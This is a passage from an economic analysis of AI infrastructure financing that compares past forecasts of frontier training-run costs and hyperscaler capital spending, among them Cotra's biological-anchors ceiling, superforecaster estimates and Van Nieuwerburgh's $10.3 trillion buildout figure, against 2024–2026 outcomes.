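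The two views conflict less than they seem to, because credit matters most if cash flow disappoints. But even the optimistic forecast is a problem for anyone planning a $200 billion cluster. Brill expects free cash flow to recover partly because capital expenditure will grow more slowly, but the largest training runs can stay on trend only if clusters keep getting more expensive. A company that financed such a cluster entirely with bonds would have to raise half to two thirds of the amount that all hyperscalers combined are expected to raise from bonds in 2026, though it could spread the sales over several years.

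A hyperscaler could reduce payouts to shareholders, sell new shares or build more slowly before it ran out of money. Smaller cloud companies and developers without a credit rating have fewer choices, and Alphabet or Nvidia could stop offering them new guarantees well before bond investors stopped lending to either company.

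## Forecasts of AI investment and how they have fared

A large campus takes years to build and longer to pay for itself, so lenders to its owner rely on a forecast. Some forecasters predict the cost of the largest single training run. Others predict the hyperscalers' total capital expenditure, which in 2026 is 400 to 1,600 times the cost of the most expensive run. A forecaster can be close on one and far off on the other.

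### Cotra's $1 billion run

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She wanted to estimate when a developer could afford enough computing to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This required forecasting how much anyone would pay for a single training run.

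She assumed that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that the cost would double about every two years at first:

cost in year t = $1 billion × 2^((t − 2025) ÷ 2)

Spending would grow more slowly as it approached 1 percent of the GDP of the world's largest economy. After that, it would grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3 percent a year.

One percent of American GDP in 2021 was $233 billion. If the cost of a training run doubles every two years, it takes 7.9 doublings, or almost 16 years, to rise from $1 billion to that level, reaching it around 2041. If the economy grows 3 percent a year in the meantime, the cost reaches one percent of GDP about two years later.

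Cotra based the pace on estimates of what a company would pay for a whole project to build a transformative model and what share of that would go to the final training run. Cotra based the ceiling on national efforts like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo moon program. Each took about 0.4 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year, so a 1 percent ceiling is generous by comparison. But governments didn't have to earn back what they spent on these projects, and private investors do, so the investors' limit could be lower than a government's if sales disappoint, or higher if sales are good enough.

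### What superforecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June through October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. One question was how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, and their forecasts doubled every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050. That is growth of about 9 percent a year, which would bring the cost of the largest run to roughly $300 million in 2050. At that rate, the cost would reach $233 billion after 12.7 doublings, in 2131, which is 90 years later than on Cotra's path. The 2131 date is an extrapolation, since the tournament's question stopped at 2050.

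Hadshar, working with the institute, compared the forecasts and found that such differences greatly affect Cotra's conclusions. With Cotra's own inputs, her model gave a 46 percent chance that the computing for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050. With the superforecasters' figures for chip prices, spending and algorithms, it gave only a 35 percent chance by 2070.

The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. One outside estimate puts the cost at $79 million, more than twice the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024. The superforecasters couldn't have known this, which partly excuses their low starting point, but the slow growth they predicted is harder to excuse because Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI had been public since 2019.

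### Extrapolating from past runs

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) used past costs rather than estimates of what a model might be worth. Its author, Ben Cottier, estimated the cost of the final training run for 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. Like Denain and Wu later, he worked from the FLOP of each run, but he used the purchase price of the chips instead of a rental price. He assumed 35 percent utilization and chips that last two years. By these estimates, costs grew about 3.1-fold a year and the most expensive run, for Google's Minerva, cost $3.27 million. Extending the trend from there gives a $233 billion run in 2032.

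The cost of the 25 largest systems since late 2015 grew only 1.6-fold a year, partly because this group starts with a few unusually expensive systems, such as AlphaGo Zero, that make later ones look less extreme. Cottier also expected growth to slow. His best guess was that a training run would cost $380 million in 2025, with a 90 percent interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion, and that the cost would then grow 1.6-fold a year. Under that forecast, the cost reaches $233 billion in 2040, with an interval for the year from 2033 to 2062.

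The table shows what each forecast implies for 2026, when the most expensive runs probably cost between $500 million and $2 billion.

| Forecast | Starting cost | Growth per year | Implied cost in 2026 | Reaches $233 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion in 2025 | 1.4-fold | $1.4 billion | About 2041 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million in 2024 | 1.09-fold | $41 million | About 2131 |
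| Cottier's simple trend, 2023 | $3.3 million in 2022 | 3.1-fold | $300 million | 2032 |
| Cottier's best guess, 2023 | $380 million in 2025 | 1.6-fold | $600 million | 2040 |

The superforecasters' predictions are too low by a factor of at least 12. Cotra's figure for 2025 was about twice the $500 million that Bengio and colleagues give for frontier training runs, but her projected path is now within the estimated range. Cottier's best guess for 2025 almost exactly matches the midrange estimate of $375 million for GPT-4.5.

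That match is partly luck. If Cottier had written the chips off over five years instead of two, his estimate for the same run would have been 60 percent lower. His method also left out electricity and networking, while the GPT-4.5 estimate uses rental prices, which cover both and include the owner's profit. His judgment still improved on the data. By itself, the trend for the largest systems predicted that a training run would cost only $80 million at the start of 2030, about what GPT-4 had probably cost in 2022.

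It is too early to judge the forecast growth rates. At the 2.4- to 3.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI later estimated, the cost of a training run would rise from $500 million in late 2025 to $233 billion between 2030 and 2033. But Epoch AI's projection of a $200 billion cluster in 2030 corresponds to a run of only about $9 billion. For the same year, Cotra's path gives $5.7 billion and Cottier's best guess is $3.8 billion. These three figures are proportionally far closer to one another than to the $57 million on the superforecasters' path.

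### Forecasts of total spending for 2024 to 2026

*Follow the Money* (Newton, 2026) puts the hyperscalers' AI capital expenditure at $235 billion in 2024 and $431 billion in 2025, with $775 billion planned for 2026. Wall Street analysts expected much less spending in 2024 and 2025. Goldman Sachs reported in December 2025 that their average forecasts at the start of each year had implied growth of about 20 percent.

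| Year | Analysts' average forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Growth of about 20% | Growth of over 50% |
| 2025 | Growth of about 20% | Growth of over 50% (83% on Newton's figures) |
| 2026 | $527 billion, as of December 2025 | About $775 billion planned |

The spending totals may not cover exactly the same companies, but that is unlikely to explain errors this large. The errors also compound from year to year. Growth of 20 percent a year from $235 billion in 2024 would bring spending to $338 billion in 2026, less than half of what the companies now plan to spend.

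The companies' own plans were a better guide than analysts' forecasts. In early February 2026, once all four had reported their results, the midpoints of the spending plans for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft totaled about $645 billion, including an outside estimate for Microsoft. By October the total was $730 billion, 13 percent more. Executives know what they have ordered, so they should forecast one year ahead better than analysts do, but it's less clear that they know much more about spending three years ahead.

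Longer forecasts also now look too low. In 2025, Morgan Stanley estimated that meeting the hyperscalers' computing needs would take about $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, as Van Nieuwerburgh recounts. By Newton's figures, the companies will have spent $1.2 trillion by the end of 2026. S&P expects them to spend another $1.3 trillion in 2027, which would leave only $400 billion of the four-year total for 2028. These figures are only roughly comparable, because hyperscalers also buy things other than AI infrastructure, and outside owners pay for some of their data centers.

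*The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, modeled its scenarios on the spread of earlier technologies to avoid extrapolating a short trend. It considered three: a two-year boom like the dotcom years, a five-year boom like the spread of personal computers, and a boom of eight years or more like the Second Industrial Revolution. In the most aggressive scenario, cumulative spending on generative AI reached $2.35 trillion by 2030. The hyperscalers' total could pass that in 2027, although not all of their spending is for generative AI. The scenario meant as an upper case may therefore prove too low, though the paper has so far been right that American capital markets could handle the financing.

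### What analysts expect for 2027

Analysts now expect the hyperscalers to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027. The totals differ partly because the forecasters count different companies.

金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026) cites the average forecast in a report by the investment bank Jefferies. Gibson's *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (2026) covers research by S&P. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce. Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* (2026) gives Morgan Stanley's forecast, which covers eight companies rather than the four in its title.

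| Forecast | Companies counted | Spending in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' average, November | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | $1.04 trillion |
| S&P, August | The same four, Oracle and SpaceX | Over $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce, October | The same four, Oracle and four Chinese companies | Over $1.5 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley, November | Eight companies | About $1.6 trillion |

Coverage explains only part of the gap. The analysts' average implies that the four largest companies' spending will grow about 42 percent from their October plans. TrendForce expects 60 percent growth for its nine companies, up from its earlier forecast of 50 percent. If spending by the four largest grew 60 percent, it would reach about $1.17 trillion, $130 billion more than the average forecast.

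Some of the increase in spending will only cover higher prices. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects component costs to push up the price of a server rack. If spending rose 60 percent and prices rose 10 percent, the companies would get about 45 percent more equipment. A forecast in dollars can therefore be correct even if computing capacity grows more slowly than a developer planned for.

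Christopher Wood, who writes the *GREED & fear* newsletter at Jefferies, disagrees with the average forecast and thinks the AI spending race may peak in 2026, or at least pause. According to 金融界's summary, the bank's report cites a clear rise in the extra yield on corporate bonds and in the cost of insuring against default, along with signs that investors are less willing to finance AI projects.

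Epoch AI had been more optimistic in August, concluding from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Anthropic's record share sale in November supports that conclusion for Anthropic. The sale is weaker evidence about the whole industry, because investors who put $81 billion into one developer may have less left for the others.

Beyond 2027, forecasts depend much more on revenue. Asset managers estimate $5 trillion in capital expenditure through 2030. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculates that to support that spending, revenue would have to grow from roughly $150 billion to $1.35 trillion in five years, or 55 percent a year. Revenue would then be almost as large as today's whole market for business software. The growth rate is plausible by recent standards, since Google's cloud business was growing 82 percent a year and Amazon's 37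 percent when Tunguz wrote.

The $5 trillion is lower than it sounds. If the count starts in 2025 and spending reaches $1.3 trillion in 2027, only about $2.5 trillion is left for the following three years. Annual spending in those years would have to average more than a third less than in 2027.

### How Van Nieuwerburgh gets to $10.3 trillion

Van Nieuwerburgh bases his forecast on construction projects instead of company budgets. He estimates that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts of data center capacity between 2025 and 2032, and that investment over those years will total about $10.3 trillion, or an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year.

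EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) gives the assumptions behind the 183-gigawatt figure. Developers have proposed about 527 gigawatts. In the central case, they finish 35 percent of that by 2032 and another 22 percent later, and abandon the remaining 43 percent.

At $41 billion per gigawatt, 183 gigawatts would cost $7.5 trillion. The rest of the $10.3 trillion comes from rising costs and from spending before 2033 on campuses that open afterwards. In Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast, costs rise by about 4 percent a year, according to 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*. At that rate, if developers paid for the average gigawatt in 2029, the 183 gigawatts would cost about $8.8 trillion, leaving $1.5 trillion for the later campuses.

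The forecast is more sensitive to the completion rate than to economic growth. Each additional tenth of the proposed capacity that developers finish by 2032 adds about 53 gigawatts, which would cost $2.2 trillion at 2025 prices. According to 许, faster economic growth would reduce AI's share of GDP to about 3.5 percent, or to 3 percent if AI itself raised real GDP growth to 4 percent a year.

The estimate has changed considerably since March 2026, when a draft by Van Nieuwerburgh put capacity at 200 gigawatts and the cost at $8.2 trillion, or 2.8 percent of GDP. By September, the capacity estimate was 9 percent lower and the cost estimate 26 percent higher. The newer estimate is more careful, since the earlier one multiplied announced capacity by the price of a campus, but after changing this much in six months it could easily change again.

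$10.3 trillion is a less extreme spending forecast than it looks. The five largest hyperscalers will have spent about $1.2 trillion in 2025 and 2026. The remaining $9.1 trillion is about $1.5 trillion a year for six years, which is roughly what TrendForce and Morgan Stanley expect for 2027. Their figures include spending outside the United States but exclude data centers that other companies pay for. On this rough comparison, spending would reach $10.3 trillion if it stayed at the 2027 level for five more years.

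The electricity figure of 183 gigawatts is harder to believe. By Van Nieuwerburgh's conversion, that much power would supply about 155 million American households, more than the country has. When he wrote the March draft, the United States had about 50 gigawatts of data centers and another 36 under construction.

Other forecasters expected much less. CSIS (2025) thought developers could bring over 80 gigawatts online by 2030, and called the power sector's ability to supply them the biggest risk. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, forecast in December 2025 that data centers would draw 106 gigawatts in 2035, according to MishTalk's *How Much Additional Power Will Data Centers Need by 2035?*. That was 36 percent above its forecast of seven months earlier, so power forecasts have been rising quickly too. Even so, if utilities keep adding power at their usual pace, supply will probably hold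 the buildout below 183 gigawatts, whatever investors are willing to pay.

### Railroads, fiber and AI as shares of GDP

Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the AI buildout would take a larger share of the economy than any earlier American infrastructure boom. His figures for those booms in the March draft differ from those in the later paper and interview.

| Boom | Share of GDP, March 2026 | Share of GDP, autumn 2026 |
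|---|---|---|
| Canals | – | About 0.66% |
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1% | About 0.5% |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% | About 1.1% |
| Telecom and fiber, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 1.10% |
| AI, 2025–2032 | 2.8% | 3.63% |

The estimate for electrification halved and the one for telecom rose by more than a third, which shows how uncertain these numbers are. In the March estimates, the AI buildout was about 17 percent larger than the railroad buildout, and in the autumn estimates it was 62 percent larger. AI ranks first in both columns, but the size of its lead depends on the dates and definitions chosen. The railroad average also covers 20 years or more, including slumps, while the AI figure covers eight years of expected boom.

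According to EconoTimes, Van Nieuwerburgh himself raised a more important problem in an interview. The railroad figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, while the AI figure includes chips, which are the nearest equivalent and make up about two thirds of the cost. AI investment in buildings and power equipment alone would average about 1.2 percent of GDP, roughly half the railroads' share. The claim that AI is the largest buildout therefore depends on counting equipment that may last only three to six years.

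For investors, the short life of the chips makes the comparison with fiber worse than the percentages suggest. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* points out that the fiber laid around 2000 was eventually useful, but its timing and financing were often wrong. That fiber could still be used when demand arrived, while a chip left unused for five years loses most of its value.

### Does a 1 percent ceiling still make sense?

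Cotra's ceiling applied to the cost of one run, but it is easy to apply it to other kinds of spending by mistake. The results are very different:

| Spending | Amount | Share of American GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive run, 2026 | Up to $2 billion | 0.006% |
| A leading cluster, 2030 | $200 billion | About 0.5% |
| Five hyperscalers' capital expenditure, 2026 | $800 billion | About 2.5% |
| AI buildout, yearly average for 2025–2032 | $1.3 trillion | 3.6% |

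Total AI investment has already exceeded the supposed limit of 1 percent of GDP. Private companies are spending several times the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak, because they expect to recover the money from customers.

Cotra's ceiling on what developers would be willing to spend, 1% of GDP, probably won't limit any single training run this decade, because developers will run short of chips long before they reach it. One percent of today's GDP is about $320 billion. A three-month run uses up a twentieth of its equipment's value, so a run that expensive would need $6.4 trillion of equipment. One developer would have to control nearly all the computing equipment in the $10.3 trillion buildout. A nine-month run would still need $2.1 trillion of equipment.

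The ceiling of 1 percent of GDP is most useful for the purchase price of a single cluster, which someone has to finance up front. A $200 billion cluster in 2030 would cost about half the ceiling, and at the recent growth of 1.9-fold a year, the next one would reach it around 2031. But lenders care about whether the developer's sales can cover the cost, and GDP is only a proxy for that. A cluster at the ceiling would cost about $380 billion, and its developer would need roughly $145 billion to $165 billion of sales a year to cover it, about twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2026. Investors would have little reason to stop at 1 percent if sales reached that level, but lower sales would mean a lower limit.

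### Why the forecasts missed

A spending forecast depends on assumptions about the technology, revenue and how much investors will pay before the revenue arrives. An error in one assumption can offset an error in another, which makes both harder to detect.

Falling chip prices are one technological source of forecasting error. Computing per frontier run has grown about fivefold a year, while its cost has grown about 3.5-fold. Someone who predicted the computing perfectly but assumed constant prices would have overestimated the cost by about 40 percent after one year, and predicted about four times the actual cost after four. A forecaster who also underestimated the growth in computing might have got the cost right by accident. The superforecasters' technological error was simpler. They didn't know how large the biggest runs already were.

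AI revenue grew faster than almost everyone expected. OpenAI's revenue was about $4 billion in 2024, and by November 2026 its annualized revenue was about $50 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from under $9 billion to about $80 billion in roughly a year. An analyst who tied capital expenditure to AI sales in early 2025 would have needed to foresee this growth to forecast 2026 spending correctly. Cotra asked what a transformative model would be worth, so she didn't need to predict the sales of the models that came before it.

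But higher revenue explains only part of the rise in capital expenditure. The four largest spenders paid out about $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, while their operations brought in about $184 billion. Suppose that this cash flow had grown 25 percent over the year, close to Meta's revenue growth. Then the companies went from spending 78 percent of their operating cash flow to spending 114 percent:

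1.25 (more cash) × 1.47 (a larger share of it spent) ≈ 1.84

On that assumption, greater willingness to spend contributed more than the extra cash did. Analysts probably misjudged willingness most, since a company's past budgets give little warning that it is about to spend more than it earns. The superforecasters made a similar mistake about single runs. Their forecast of 9 percent growth a year left almost no room for developers to become more willing to pay as their models improved. Forecasters can just as easily overestimate willingness. GATE's planner would have invested around 60 times what the hyperscalers did in 2025.

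Forecasts have been too low for three years, but the next one may not be. Weak sales would both reduce the companies' cash and make them and their lenders more cautious. If the four companies' cash flow fell by 10 percent and they went back to spending 78 percent of it on capital expenditure, that expenditure would drop by 39 percent. Forecasters who treat revenue and willingness to invest as separate risks missed the rise and will miss a fall of that size.
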